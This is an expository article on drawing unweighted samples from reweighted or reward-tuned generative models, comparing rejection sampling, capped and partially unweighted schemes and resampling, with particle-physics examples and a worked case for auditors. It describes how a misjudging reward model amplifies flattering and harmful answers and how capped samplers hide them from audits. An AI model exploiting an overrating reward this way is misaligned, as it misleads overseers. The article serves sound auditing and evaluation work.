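# Unweighted samples from reweighted generative models, and whether they show an auditor the weighted behaviour

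## Weighted models, weighted samples and unweighted samples

A generative model produces random outputs, such as sentences, images or simulated particle collisions, some with higher probability than others. Reweighting the model means assigning each output a non-negative number, its weight, and multiplying the output's probability by that weight. Rescaling the probabilities so that they again sum to one gives a new distribution, in which outputs with large weights are more common than before. The model itself is unchanged and still samples from the original distribution. Sampling from the new distribution requires a further procedure, and most such procedures add computing time, reduce accuracy or do both.

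In particle physics, the weight is often a density ratio, an estimate of how much more often nature (or a slower and better simulator) produces an output than the model does. *DCTRGAN* (2020) describes such a correction for neural-network simulators and notes that reweighting improves only the relative density of examples, not the fidelity of each one. For language models, the weight can be a filter. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse, where text with a curse word gets weight zero and all other text gets weight one. More often, the weight comes from a reward, a score for how good an answer is, and grows exponentially with that score.

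Auditors, meaning people who check a model's behaviour by reading and counting its outputs, would usually rather have an unweighted sample, in which all outputs count equally. A weighted sample, in which one transcript may count for a hundred others, is awkward to read and easy to misjudge. The difficulty is getting an unweighted sample that still shows what the weighted model does.

### Proposal, weight and target

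Write g(x) for the probability with which a sampler actually produces output x. Statisticians call g the proposal. The target distribution π is the one of interest, and the weight w connects the two:

π(x) = g(x) · w(x) / Z, where Z = Σ g(x) · w(x) over all outputs x.

The normalising constant Z is the average weight under the proposal. Multiplying every weight by ten multiplies Z by ten but does not change π, so the weights only need to be correct up to a constant factor. Valassi, Yazgan and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Monte Carlo event generator software for High-Luminosity LHC*, describe the same scheme for collider physics. Their weight is f(x)/g(x), where f comes from theory and describes how likely each configuration of particles is. The average weight estimates the integral of f, which is a cross section, a measure of how often a particular kind of collision happens. For physicists,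 Z is therefore itself a prediction.

An example with three kinds of answer shows most of what can go wrong. Suppose a language model, before weighting, answers a certain class of questions in an ordinary way 90% of the time, flatters the user 9.9% of the time, and gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time. The weights for these answers are 1, 4 and 100 respectively. They might come from a reward model that somewhat overrates flattery and, on rare occasions, badly overrates something harmful.

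| Answer | Base probability | Weight | Product | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 0.900 | 1 | 0.900 | 64.5% |
| B, flattering | 0.099 | 4 | 0.396 | 28.4% |
| C, harmful | 0.001 | 100 | 0.100 | 7.2% |
| Total | 1.000 | | Z = 1.396 | 100% (before rounding) |

Harmful answers rise from one in a thousand to about one in fourteen. The increase is a factor of 72 rather than 100 because the other weights also raise Z.

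The proposal is often the base model, as in this table, but it doesn't have to be. If a special prompt made harmful answers ten times as common, at 1%, each would carry weight 10 instead of 100, and the target would stay the same. However, an output that the proposal never gives will still be absent after any reweighting.

The most direct way to use weighted outputs is to leave them weighted. To estimate how common some behaviour is under the target, take n draws x₁, …, xₙ from the proposal, let f(x) be 1 for outputs that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest, and compute

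Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ) / Σ wᵢ.

This self-normalised weighted average does not require Z, because any constant factor in the weights cancels. *Event generation with Sherpa 3* (2024), the reference paper for one of the main collision simulators, instead divides by the number of attempted draws. This works because Sherpa's weights have an absolute physical scale, which reward weights normally lack.

A batch of 1,000 draws from the base model contains on average 900 ordinary answers, 99 flattering answers and one harmful answer, with a total weight of 1,396. A batch with exactly these counts gives the correct estimate of the harmful share, 100/1,396 or 7.2%. But about 37% of batches contain no harmful answers and give an estimate of zero, while a batch with two gives an estimate of about 13%.

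### Distances between distributions

Every method for producing an unweighted sample draws from a distribution near the target, and total variation distance measures how near. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The base model and the target differ most on the event "the answer is ordinary", which has probability 90% under the base model and 64.5% under the target, so the distance is 0.255. For any yes-or-no property an auditor counts, the frequency under the base model is therefore within 25.5 percentage points of the frequency under the target.

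The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log ratio of two distributions, with the average running over the first:

KL(a‖b) = Σ a(x) log [a(x)/b(x)].

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and its value depends on their order. In the example, with natural logarithms, KL(target‖base) is 0.390 and KL(base‖target) is 0.192. Harmful answers contribute 0.306 to the first figure and −0.004 to the second, because they are fairly common under the target but rare under the base model.

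The direction of the KL divergence matters most when a sampler never produces something that the target does. For example, a sampler might give ordinary and flattering answers in the right ratio but never a harmful one. KL(target‖sampler) is then infinite, because the target gives harmful answers positive probability, even though the total variation distance is only 0.072 and KL(sampler‖target) is only 0.074. A claim that a sampler is close to its target in KL therefore means little without the direction. For rare behaviours, KL(target‖sampler) is more informative because it averages over the target.

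### Why a reward-trained model can count as a reweighted one

Developers commonly tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on human judgements, then adjust the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for drifting away from the base model p. For a candidate model m, a reward r and a temperature β that sets the strength of the penalty, the objective is

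J(m) = E_m[r] − β · KL(m‖p),

where E_m[r] is the average reward of m's outputs. A few lines of algebra identify the best possible m. Since r(x) = β log e^{r(x)/β}, both terms fit under one logarithm:

J(m) = −β Σ m(x) log [ m(x) / (p(x) e^{r(x)/β}) ].

Now treat e^{r(x)/β} as a weight w(x) on the base model, with Z its average under p and π(x) = p(x)w(x)/Z the resulting target. The denominator inside the logarithm equals Z · π(x), so

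J(m) = β log Z − β · KL(m‖π).

The first term does not depend on m, and the second is never positive and is zero only when m equals π. The optimum is therefore π, the reward-tilted distribution, which is the base model reweighted by the exponential of reward over temperature. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives essentially this proof, assuming only that Z is finite. By the last line, a suboptimal model falls short of the optimum by β times its KL divergence from π.

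The running example fits this scheme with a temperature of 1 and rewards of 0, 1.39 and 4.61, the logarithms of the weights. The target scores 0.334 on the objective and the base model scores 0.142. The difference, 0.192, is the KL(base‖target) from the previous section. A model that gave only harmful answers would get the highest reward, 4.61, but a penalty of 6.91 would reduce its score to −2.30.

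The result is much older than RLHF. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the same exponential form through statistical physics, control theory and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and writes that the literature on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, the reward as evidence and the tilted distribution as the posterior. They argue that the problem is about distributions only because of the KL penalty, since without it the best policy puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward.

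A particular trained model may not reach the optimum, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that many practical algorithms optimise surrogates that only approximate the objective above. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) explicitly adopt the tilt as a simplifying assumption and use it to study a case very close to the running example. Their base model gives bad outputs with a small probability ε, and a language model standing in for human experts as the judge mistakenly rewards them. The judge looks well calibrated on samples from the base model, since its average error there is of order ε. Stronger optimisation exponentially raises the weight of a bad output relative to a good one, and once that relative weight reaches (1 − ε)/ε, half of all outputs are bad. With ε = 0.001 the threshold is 999,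 about ten times the weight of a harmful answer in the running example. An auditor who read only the base model's transcripts would have very little evidence of this problem.

### Target, sampler and deployed system

Once a model is reweighted, a claim such as "the model gives harmful answers 7% of the time" is ambiguous. It could describe the ideal target, which the base model and the weights fully define even if no one can sample from it. It could also describe the output of a particular sampler used to approximate the target, or the deployed distribution, which is the outputs that users of the running system receive.

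These can differ greatly even in the small example. Under the target, 7.2% of answers are harmful. Suppose a sampler draws two answers from the base model and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. A pair contains a harmful answer 0.2% of the time, so the sampler returns one at most that often. If the developer instead trains a model that matches the target exactly, and adds a filter that catches nine in ten harmful answers and requests a new answer each time, users see harmful answers about 0.8% of the time.

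Theoretical work usually distinguishes the target distribution from the sampler. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses one symbol for the tilted distribution and another for the distribution of what its selection procedure returns from n candidates, and bounds the gap between them. Korbak and colleagues likewise treat defining the target and approximating it as two steps that can fail in different ways: the weights may not reflect what people want, or the sampler may not match the distribution that the weights define. Neither analysis covers the deployed distribution, which depends on factors that careful sampling cannot supply, such as the prompts users send and the filters around the model.

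### What an auditor wants from a sample

Each kind of answer should appear in a sample about as often as it does in the target, so that an auditor can estimate its rate by counting. A sample of 1,000 outputs should contain about 645 ordinary answers, 284 flattering ones and 72 harmful ones, with some random variation.

The draws should also be independent, because the error bars depend on it. With 1,000 independent draws, the standard error on the harmful share is about 0.8 percentage points. If a sampler instead produced 100 independent transcripts and made ten near-copies of each, the estimated harmful share would still be right on average, but its standard error would be that of 100 draws, 2.6 points. An auditor who treated the 1,000 transcripts as independent would be far too confident in the estimate.

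The transcripts should also be suitable for reading one by one, with each representing the same amount of behaviour. The weighted sample does worst on this requirement. Of 1,000 weighted transcripts from the base model, about 900 are ordinary and take up nine tenths of the reader's time. What the reader learns about harmful answers, such as what they look like and what sort of question prompts them, typically comes from a single transcript. If the reader mislabels that transcript, the estimated rate drops from 7.2% to zero.

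Unweighting cannot supply answers that were never drawn. To get 72 distinct harmful answers, somebody has to draw roughly 72,000 answers from the base model and discard nearly all of them. This takes a lot of computing time, but it is standard practice in one field.

### Why physicists unweight

Particle physicists have dealt with weighted samples for decades. They simulate collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the proton collider at CERN, in stages. An event generator first computes from theory which particles come out of a collision, and each simulated collision is called an "event". Detector simulation then tracks every particle through the detector's material, and reconstruction software converts the simulated signals into the same form as real data. The generator's events come with weights because it draws them from a convenient density g and computes the theoretical value f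 only afterwards.

The later stages take the most computing time. *Reweighting simulated events using machine-learning techniques in the CMS experiment* (2024) attributes more than 75% of the total processor time for simulated samples to detector simulation and reconstruction. According to *Radiative Corrections* (2023), the central theoretical calculation for an event usually takes under a second, while realistic detector simulation can take hours. A tiny weight doesn't make an event faster to simulate, so passing on raw weighted events would use a great deal of computing on events that barely contribute to the result, as Bothmann, Janßen and colleagues explain in *Efficient many-jet event generation with Flow Matching* (2025). Physicists therefore unweight first, keeping each event with a probability proportional to its weight and discarding the rest. The events they pass on all count the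 same and take up less storage.

They accept very large losses for this. According to *Event generation with Sherpa 3*, often fewer than one event in a thousand survives for complicated collisions, yet unweighting is the program's default. The losses have a noticeable but tolerable effect on the computing budget. Valassi and colleagues estimated that event generation, including discarded events, took about 12% of the computing allocation of ATLAS and 5% of that of CMS, the two general-purpose LHC experiments. Each experiment runs around ten billion events through full simulation for every year of data. *Efficient Event Generation for High-Multiplicity LHC Processes* (Bothmann, Isaacson and colleagues, 2026) cites more recent projections of 17% and 9% for the upgraded collider.

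Physicists have two other reasons to unweight events. *Electroweak Gauge Bosons at Future Electron-Positron Colliders*, written in the days of CERN's previous collider, treats keeping track of weights as trivial but objects that weighted events can exercise the simulated detector mostly in regions where the experiment expects few real events. The weights correct the final averages, but most of the simulation has still gone into those regions. A reader with 900 ordinary transcripts is in much the same position. Unweighted samples are also the easiest to compare with data, because real collisions arrive with unit weight, as Backes, Butter and colleagues (2021) note in *How to GAN Event Unweighting*, and so all the information in them lies in how often each kind occurs.

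Valassi and colleagues report that theorists typically keep their weighted events, since they mainly want cross sections and use only a fast approximation of the detector, if any. Experimentalists also keep weights when they deliberately oversample a rare region. The choice depends on what happens to each event next. An auditor who passes transcripts to a fast automatic classifier is in the theorists' position and may do well to keep the weights. If the transcripts instead go to human readers, who take several minutes a page, the auditor has the experimentalists' reasons to unweight.

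## Rejection sampling, and what happens when the largest weight is unknown

Statisticians call the physicists' unweighting procedure rejection sampling, which John von Neumann described in 1951. It produces independent, equally weighted draws from the exact target, so it meets every requirement set out in the previous section. However, it only works if the user knows the largest weight of any output, and for a reweighted language model the user usually has to guess that number.

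### The algorithm and its proof

Let M be a number at least as large as every weight. The sampler repeats four steps:

1. Draw an output x from the proposal g.
2. Compute its weight w(x).
3. Draw a random number u, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
4. Keep x if u is less than w(x)/M. Otherwise discard it.

To see that the kept outputs follow the target, consider a single trial. It produces x and keeps it with probability g(x) · w(x)/M. Adding this up over all outputs gives the acceptance rate, Z/M, since Z is the average weight under the proposal. The first kept output is x if some number of trials end in rejection and the next one produces and keeps x. The probability of this is

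Σᵢ (1 − Z/M)^(i−1) · g(x)w(x)/M = (M/Z) · g(x)w(x)/M = g(x)w(x)/Z = π(x),

where i runs over 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the geometric series sums to M/Z. After each acceptance the sampler starts afresh with new random numbers, so the next kept output has the same distribution and does not depend on the earlier ones.

Like the self-normalised average, the sampler doesn't require Z. If M is twice as large as necessary, the sample is still exact but takes twice as many draws. If M is too small, w(x)/M exceeds one for some outputs, so it is no longer a probability and the proof fails.

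In the running example the largest weight is 100, so rejection sampling keeps an ordinary answer with probability 1%, a flattering answer with probability 4%, and a harmful answer with probability 100%. Out of 100,000 draws from the base model, it keeps about 900 ordinary, 396 flattering and 100 harmful answers, the same proportions as in the target. The acceptance rate is 1.4%, so a sample of 1,000 takes about 71,600 draws.

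When the weight is a zero-or-one filter, the largest weight, M, is known to be 1, and rejection sampling discards whatever fails the filter. *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021) did this with GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, keeping only texts that contained the word "Wikileaks". The resulting sample was exact, but only about one text in 10,000 passed.

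A guaranteed maximum can also be too high to be practical. If a reward always lies between 0 and 1 and the temperature is 0.05, no weight can exceed e^20, about 485 million. But if the best outputs in practice have a reward of 0.7, the largest weight that occurs is e^14, about 1.2 million, and a sampler that uses the guaranteed maximum needs about 400 times as many draws as one that uses the largest actual weight. When the proposal is a different model from the base model, such as a fine-tuned version, the weight also contains a ratio of the two models' probabilities. Eikema and colleagues note that this ratio may have no upper limit, or none that anyone can calculate.

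Even with a suitable maximum, rejection sampling can require a great many evaluations. In *Unweighting multijet event generation using factorisation-aware neural networks*, Janßen, Maître and colleagues (2023) report that some important LHC processes need around 100,000 evaluations of a slow-to-compute formula for a single unweighted event.

### When a pilot run sets the maximum

When the largest possible weight is unknown, the usual approach is to draw a pilot sample and use the largest weight in it as M. Suppose an auditor draws 500 answers from the base model in the running example. Each has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, so the probability that the pilot contains no harmful answer is 0.999^500, or 61%. In that case, the largest weight comes from the flattering answers, of which there will be about 50, and the auditor sets M at 4.

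Nothing in the pilot suggests a problem. Its average weight is about 1.3, which predicts an acceptance rate of about 32%, and the main run accepts about that share of its draws. The sampler appears to be 23 times as efficient as it would be with the correct maximum. A longer pilot helps, but one with 3,000 draws still has a 5% chance of missing harmful answers altogether. For a behaviour that the base model shows once in a million answers, getting the chance of missing it down to 5% takes three million draws.

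Eventually the main run produces a harmful answer with weight 100, so w/M is 25. The program accepts an answer when a random number between 0 and 1 is less than w/M, so it always accepts this one, without an error message. Whether the sample is right depends on what the program records next.

If the program simply adds the harmful answer to the sample, that answer counts once, like every other answer. Per 1,000 draws, the sample then contains 225 ordinary answers, 99 flattering answers and one harmful answer. The harmful share is 1/325, or 0.31%, when it should be 7.2%.

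In the standard algorithm for collision simulators, a surviving event whose weight w exceeds M instead keeps a leftover weight of w/M, called an overweight, and all other survivors have weight 1. *Accelerating Monte Carlo event generation* (Danziger, Janßen and colleagues, 2022) describes this algorithm. In the example, the harmful answer then counts 25 times, so the total weight of the survivors is 225 + 99 + 25 = 349 and the harmful share is 25/349, which is again 7.2%.

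This correction works however bad the guess for M was. An output survives with probability min(1, w/M) and then carries a weight of max(1, w/M). One of these numbers is always 1 and the other is w/M, so their product is w/M. On average, each output therefore contributes to the sample in proportion to its true weight. *Accelerating multijet-merged event generation with neural network matrix element surrogates* (Herrmann, Janßen and colleagues, 2025) describes overweights as a rescue system for when a finite pilot run has underestimated the maximum.

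An overweighted sample is right on average, but it can be much less precise than its size suggests. Danziger and colleagues measure the loss with Kish's effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 1,000 survivors in the running example with M at 4, it comes to about 395. This is too optimistic for estimating how often harmful answers occur, because Kish's formula doesn't depend on what is being counted, and here all the overweights fall on harmful answers. The 1,000 survivors include only about three of them, each counting for 25, and the standard error on the harmful share is 3.8 percentage points. An exact sample of 46 answers would be as precise. There is also a 5% chance that the sample contains no harmful answers, and therefore no overweights, so that it looks perfectly unweighted.

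An auditor who wants strictly equal weights can instead raise M and thin the sample again. This requires storing each draw's weight and its random number u. When a weight of 100 turns up, the program sets M to 100 and repeats the original test on every draw it has kept so far. About 14 of every 325 draws that survived under the old M survive under the new one. Raising M only for later draws would leave the early part of the sample with the wrong distribution. Eikema and colleagues describe a version of this procedure that raises M as far as possible while keeping the acceptance rate at or above a level the user chooses. They also cite an older method, empirical supremum rejection sampling, that always raises M to the largest weight seen so far.

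### Maxima that physicists lower on purpose

In collider physics, simulators normally set the maximum for rejection sampling below the largest weight, even when a long pilot run has found that weight. Physicists attach overweights to the few events above the chosen maximum and call the result partially unweighted. Danziger and colleagues explain that using the largest weight would reduce the acceptance rate to almost nothing, because a handful of events have extremely large weights.

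One common rule is to sort the pilot's weights and pick the lowest M for which the overweight events, those with weights above M, carry at most a fixed fraction of the summed weight. Sherpa, the simulator from the previous section, uses 0.1% by default. Janßen and colleagues use the same fraction and stress that the technique is unbiased, provided that the overweights stay attached to their events.

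A second rule, from *Efficient phase-space generation for hadron collider event simulation* (Bothmann, Childers and colleagues, 2023), sets M to the median of 100 maxima. Each maximum is the largest weight in a set of events resampled from a large pilot. A single extreme event has little influence on the median because it appears in only some of the sets. Even with this reduced maximum, efficiency falls quickly as collisions become more complicated. With Sherpa's standard proposal, about 7% of events survive when a W boson is produced with one jet (a spray of particles from a quark or gluon), but only 0.004% survive when it is produced with five.

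In the running example, harmful answers carry 7.2% of the total weight, far more than 0.1%, so the first rule leaves M at 100 if the pilot contains them in roughly the right proportion. Under the median rule, M depends on the size of each set. With 100 independent sets of 500 draws, about 50 harmful answers turn up in total, each with a weight of 100, but only about 39% of the sets contain any, so the median of the maxima is almost always 4. If the pilot contains no harmful answers, both rules set M at 4.

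This matters less for physicists, because the overweights correct the averages and are usually small. In one test, Danziger and colleagues generated 100,000 partially unweighted events for a Z boson with four jets. Overweights rarely exceeded 3, the largest was about 9, and the effective sample size was 99.6% of the actual one. But someone who uses the reduced maximum without the overweights gets the 0.31% from the previous section.

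### A cheap weight before an expensive one

Rejection sampling computes the weight of every draw, including the great majority that it then discards. When the weight is slow to compute, most of the computing time is therefore wasted. Danziger and colleagues reduced this waste with a surrogate, a neural network trained to predict the weight. In their first example, the full calculation took 85 milliseconds per event and the network took 0.13 milliseconds, making it about 650 times faster.

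The scheme has two rejection steps. The first one uses the predicted weight s and accepts with probability s/s_max. For the survivors only, the program computes the true weight w and the ratio r = w/s, and accepts with probability r/r_max. The probability of passing both steps is

(s/s_max) · (w/s)/r_max = w/(s_max · r_max).

The prediction s cancels, so the final sample follows the target exactly even if the network is inaccurate. A poor network only makes the procedure slower. However, the procedure now requires estimating two maxima, and a network that badly underestimates a few weights makes r_max very large. Danziger and colleagues used reduced maxima for both steps and attached overweights.

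The new scheme was up to 10.4 times as fast as ordinary rejection sampling. That speed-up was for a W boson with four jets in a process with many gluons, where the effective sample size was 93% of the actual one. For a related process that involved only quarks, the scheme was four times slower than ordinary rejection sampling, and the effective sample size fell to 43%. The full weight took just 3 milliseconds to compute there, so there was less time to save, and the network's predictions were worse.

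A very fast surrogate does not guarantee a large speed-up either. In a process that produces a pair of top quarks, the network was about 39,000 times faster than the full calculation, but the overall gain was only 3.9. Ordinary rejection sampling needed about 91 full calculations per accepted event. The surrogate only reduced this to about 23, because about one in 23 events that reached the second step survived it. Better predictions can reduce that number further. Janßen and colleagues built known properties of the theory into the network and obtained speed-ups between 16 and 350 for individual processes. When Herrmann and colleagues moved to a realistic simulation of Z bosons with up to six jets, the total generation time fell by more than a factor of ten. They also improved the second step. If an event exceeds the maximum in the first step, they multiply the excess into r, so that the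 second rejection can remove some of it and fewer overweights remain.

The same scheme would suit a language model whose weights come from an expensive judge, such as a panel of people or a much larger model. Suppose a cheap reward model correctly gives ordinary answers a weight of 1 and flattering answers a weight of 4, but wrongly gives harmful answers 4 as well. The first step accepts 32.5% of draws. In the second step, r is 1 for ordinary and flattering answers and 25 for harmful ones. With r_max set to 25, the final shares match the target exactly, and the judge scores only about a third of the draws. But if the cheap model gives harmful answers a weight of zero, none of them reaches the judge, and no later correction can restore them. The predicted weight can be wrong by any factor, as long as it is positive wherever the true weight is.

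A surrogate saves time on rejected draws, but reducing their number takes a better proposal. Janßen, Poncelet and Schumann (2025), in *Sampling NNLO QCD phase space with normalizing flows*, trained neural networks to propose collisions in nearly the right proportions for a particularly demanding type of calculation. Unweighting then kept more events, and the computation needed to estimate a cross section to a given precision fell by a factor of eight.

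In the running example, the special prompt that makes harmful answers ten times as common would lower the largest weight to 10 and raise the acceptance rate from 1.4% to 14%. A pilot of 500 draws would then miss harmful answers less than 1% of the time. The weights now also require the probability of each answer with and without the prompt, which anyone with full access to the model can easily compute. Eikema and colleagues tried five such prompts for their "Wikileaks" texts. All were less accurate starting points than a model fine-tuned for the purpose, and some worked notably better than others.

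### Quasi-rejection sampling

Eikema and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately use a maximum that is too low, attach no overweights, and measure how far the result is from the target. They call this quasi-rejection sampling. They describe targets as energy-based models, which here means non-negative scores that need not sum to one, such as g(x)w(x).

The user chooses a cap c, and the sampler accepts each draw with probability min(1, w(x)/c). The proof at the start of this section carries over once min(w, c) replaces w. The accepted outputs are independent draws from the capped distribution

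π_c(x) = g(x) · min(w(x), c) / Z_c, where Z_c = Σ g(x) · min(w(x), c),

and the acceptance rate is Z_c/c. Raising the cap lowers the acceptance rate and brings the capped distribution closer to the target. If c is at least as large as every weight, the method is ordinary rejection sampling. Eikema and colleagues point out that others had noticed the capped distribution before them. In a method from 1998 called rejection control, statisticians used it to avoid expensive calculations on low-weight samples, and they then corrected for it.

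The new contribution is a way to choose between speed and accuracy, based on a simple bound. The total variation distance between the target and the capped distribution is never more than the target probability of outputs whose weight exceeds the cap:

TV(π, π_c) ≤ π(w > c).

The total variation distance between π and π_c is the largest gap between their probabilities for any event. The gap is largest for the set of outputs where π(x) > π_c(x). Capping can only reduce weights, so Z_c is at most Z. An output with a weight of at most c keeps its numerator g(x)w(x), and its denominator stays the same or shrinks, so its probability can't fall. Only outputs with weights above c can lose probability, and none can lose more than it had. The total variation distance is therefore at most π(w > c).

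If the proposal can produce every output the target can, the bound falls to zero as the cap rises. Otherwise, it levels off at the target probability of the outputs the proposal never produces.

We can estimate all these quantities for every cap from a single batch of proposal draws, without running the sampler. For example, the acceptance rate is the average of min(1, w/c) over the batch, and the total variation distance is half the average of |w/Z − min(w, c)/Z_c|. Eikema and colleagues regard such diagnostics as a major advantage over Markov chain methods, which offer nothing comparable.

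However, the diagnostics can be wrong if the batch misses the largest weights. If the batch is the pilot of 500 answers with no harmful ones, no weight in it exceeds 4. With a cap of 4, the estimated distance and the estimated bound are then both zero, while the true distance is 0.069. Eikema and colleagues used a million draws per proposal for their language experiments, which would be ample for a behaviour with a base probability of 0.1% but not for one with a base probability of one in ten million.

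### The Poisson test and the GPT-2 biographies

For their first test, Eikema and colleagues used two Poisson distributions, which describe random counts such as hourly calls to a switchboard. The proposal had a mean of 10 and the target a mean of 11. The weight of a count x is 1.1^x/e, which grows without limit, so ordinary rejection sampling is impossible. In five experiments with ten million draws each, the total variation distance fell below 0.0001 at an acceptance rate of 0.25.

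This is an easy case. An acceptance rate of 0.25 corresponds to a cap of about 4, and only counts of 26 or more have weights above that. Their total probability under the target is about 0.00008. The weights also rise by only 10% from one count to the next, so a count of 26 loses less than a tenth of its proper share. In the running example, by contrast, outputs above the cap make up 7.2% of the target, and the weight jumps from 4 to 100.

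The language experiments used GPT-2, which is now many generations out of date, but the sampling mathematics still holds, and one of the experiments shows particularly well what a capped sample can hide. Its base model was GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. Eikema and colleagues wanted biographies that were all about scientists and half about women, but otherwise as close as possible to what the base model writes. The weights that achieve this are exponential in the two features, much like the reward weights in the previous section. Simple word counts determined the features, using a list of professional terms for scientists and the ratio of female to male pronouns for gender.

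Only 0.14% of the base model's biographies were about women scientists, so the base model would have made a poor proposal. The researchers instead used a model that earlier work had trained to imitate the target. The acceptance rates below are for this trained proposal.

| Source of the biographies | About scientists | About women |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| Trained proposal | 69.0% | 27.3% |
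| Capped sampler, acceptance rate 0.1 | 99.7% | 44.8% |
| Capped sampler, acceptance rate 0.001 | 99.8% | 49.5% |
| Intended values | 100% | 50% |

At an acceptance rate of 0.1, the two features are off from their intended values by only 0.3 and 5.2 percentage points, but the total variation distance from the target is still 0.27. This means that some set of biographies is 27 percentage points more probable under the target than under the sampler. Someone who checked only the two features might well settle for this acceptance rate, which needs 99% fewer draws than the stricter setting.

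Matching headline statistics is weak evidence that two distributions match, because many different distributions share the same statistics. A program that printed the same two biographies repeatedly, one of a male scientist and one of a female scientist, would score perfectly on both features. The capped sampler has a much milder version of this problem. The true target has the lowest KL divergence from the base model that the two requirements allow, and Eikema and colleagues tracked this divergence for the capped sampler. As the cap rose, the divergence first increased steeply while the features approached their intended values, then gradually fell and levelled off, so the rest of the distribution took longer to get right than the features did.

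In an even simpler case from the "Wikileaks" experiment, one uses the fine-tuned model as the proposal and discards every text without the word. All the remaining texts contain it, as in the target, but they occur in the fine-tuned model's proportions, not GPT-2's. According to Eikema and colleagues, this filter corresponds to quasi-rejection sampling at a high acceptance rate, where accuracy is lowest.

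They did check their estimates against actual samples. For 50,000 accepted outputs at each of three acceptance rates, the measured features closely matched the values they had predicted from the weighted draws. This supports the feature estimates but does not independently test the estimated distances, which no one can read directly from an unweighted sample.

A low acceptance rate doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In a smaller experiment on paraphrasing, Eikema and colleagues sought sentences that have high probability under GPT-2 and mean nearly the same as a given sentence. They generated proposals by translating the given sentence into German and back. At an acceptance rate of one in 100,000, the total variation distance was near zero for one of three test sentences, 0.20 for another and 0.42 for the third. For the latter two, the proposal distribution was too far from the target for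 even this much rejection to make the samples accurate.

### A cap of 4 in the running example

With a cap of 4, the sampler in the running example accepts an ordinary answer with probability 1/4 and always accepts flattering and harmful answers. The capped normalising constant is 0.900 + 0.396 + 0.004 = 1.300, so the acceptance rate is 1.300/4, or 32.5%. Ordinary answers make up 69.2% of the sample, flattering answers 30.5% and harmful answers 0.31%. The ordinary and flattering shares are too high by 4.8 and 2.1 percentage points, and the harmful share is too low by 6.9 points. The total variation distance is therefore 0.069, just under the bound of 0.072.

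The sample understates harmful answers by a factor of 23, and an auditor could easily be reassured by the figure of 0.31%. The distance of 0.069 also seems small. It is about a quarter of the distance between the base model and the target, and about a quarter of the distance for the biographies at an acceptance rate of 0.1.

Total variation distance limits the error in percentage points. For flattering answers, a guarantee of 6.9 points either way is informative. For a behaviour that makes up 0.31% of the sample, the same guarantee allows any target share between zero and 7.2%, and the true value is at the very top of that range. The relative error follows a different formula,

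π(x)/π_c(x) = (Z_c/Z) · max(1, w(x)/c),

which for harmful answers gives (1.300/1.396) · 25, or 23.3. How badly a capped sample understates an output thus depends mainly on how far its weight exceeds the cap, and the total variation distance can be small even when that ratio is enormous. KL(target‖sampler) is 0.159 here. That is better than the 0.390 of the base model, but far from negligible.

Raising the cap shrinks the error slowly:

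| Cap | Acceptance rate | Draws needed for 1,000 outputs | Harmful share | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.5% | 3,100 | 0.31% | 0.069 |
| 10 | 13.1% | 7,700 | 0.77% | 0.064 |
| 25 | 5.3% | 18,900 | 1.9% | 0.053 |
| 50 | 2.7% | 37,100 | 3.7% | 0.034 |
| 100 | 1.4% | 71,600 | 7.2% | 0 |

The bound doesn't help in choosing between these caps, because it is 0.072 for every cap from 4 to just below 100. The sampler always keeps harmful answers at each cap in the table, so the final sample contains as many of them as the base model produced. With a higher cap, the sampler rejects more of the ordinary and flattering answers, so it has to draw more answers from the base model to fill the sample.

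The error also has a predictable direction, because a cap shifts probability from the outputs with the largest weights to the rest. If the weight comes from a reward, a capped sample underrepresents the outputs with the highest reward. This makes the weighted model look slightly worse than it is when those outputs are excellent answers, and safer than it is when they are harmful answers that the reward model has badly overrated.

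## Resampling from a finite pool, and best-of-n selection

Rejection sampling needs a maximum weight, which usually has to be guessed for a reweighted language model. Sampling-importance-resampling (SIR) doesn't need one. It draws a fixed number of outputs and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. The chosen output follows the target distribution only approximately, and the approximation is worst for rare outputs with large weights.

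### One pick from a pool

The sampler works as follows:

1. Draw n candidates independently from the proposal g. These form the pool.
2. Compute the weight of each candidate.
3. Pick one candidate at random, with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of the pool.

A pool of one returns a draw from the proposal. A very large pool contains each kind of output in nearly the proposal's proportions, and sampling from the pool by weight turns these into nearly the target's proportions. Pools of practical size give a distribution between the proposal and the target.

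To find the exact distribution of the pick, start with the first candidate. It is a particular output x with probability g(x). If the other n − 1 candidates have a total weight of S, the sampler then picks it with probability w(x)/(w(x) + S). The same holds for each of the n candidates, so the pick is x with probability

P_n(x) = n · g(x) · E[ w(x) / (w(x) + S) ],

where E averages over the other candidates. If all weights are equal, the fraction is 1/n, the factor n cancels it, and the result is g(x), as it should be.

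*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves this formula for reward weights. *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting* (Grover, Song and colleagues, 2019) omits the factor n, so its probabilities add up to 1/n instead of 1 and would all shrink to zero as the pool grows. The error is only in the formula, and the paper's algorithm is correct.

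For the running example, the formula gives these shares:

| Pool size | Pools with a harmful answer | Ordinary | Flattering | Harmful | Total variation distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.10% | 0.255 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 73.4% | 25.7% | 0.89% | 0.089 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 66.9% | 28.8% | 4.3% | 0.029 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 64.8% | 28.5% | 6.7% | 0.0044 |
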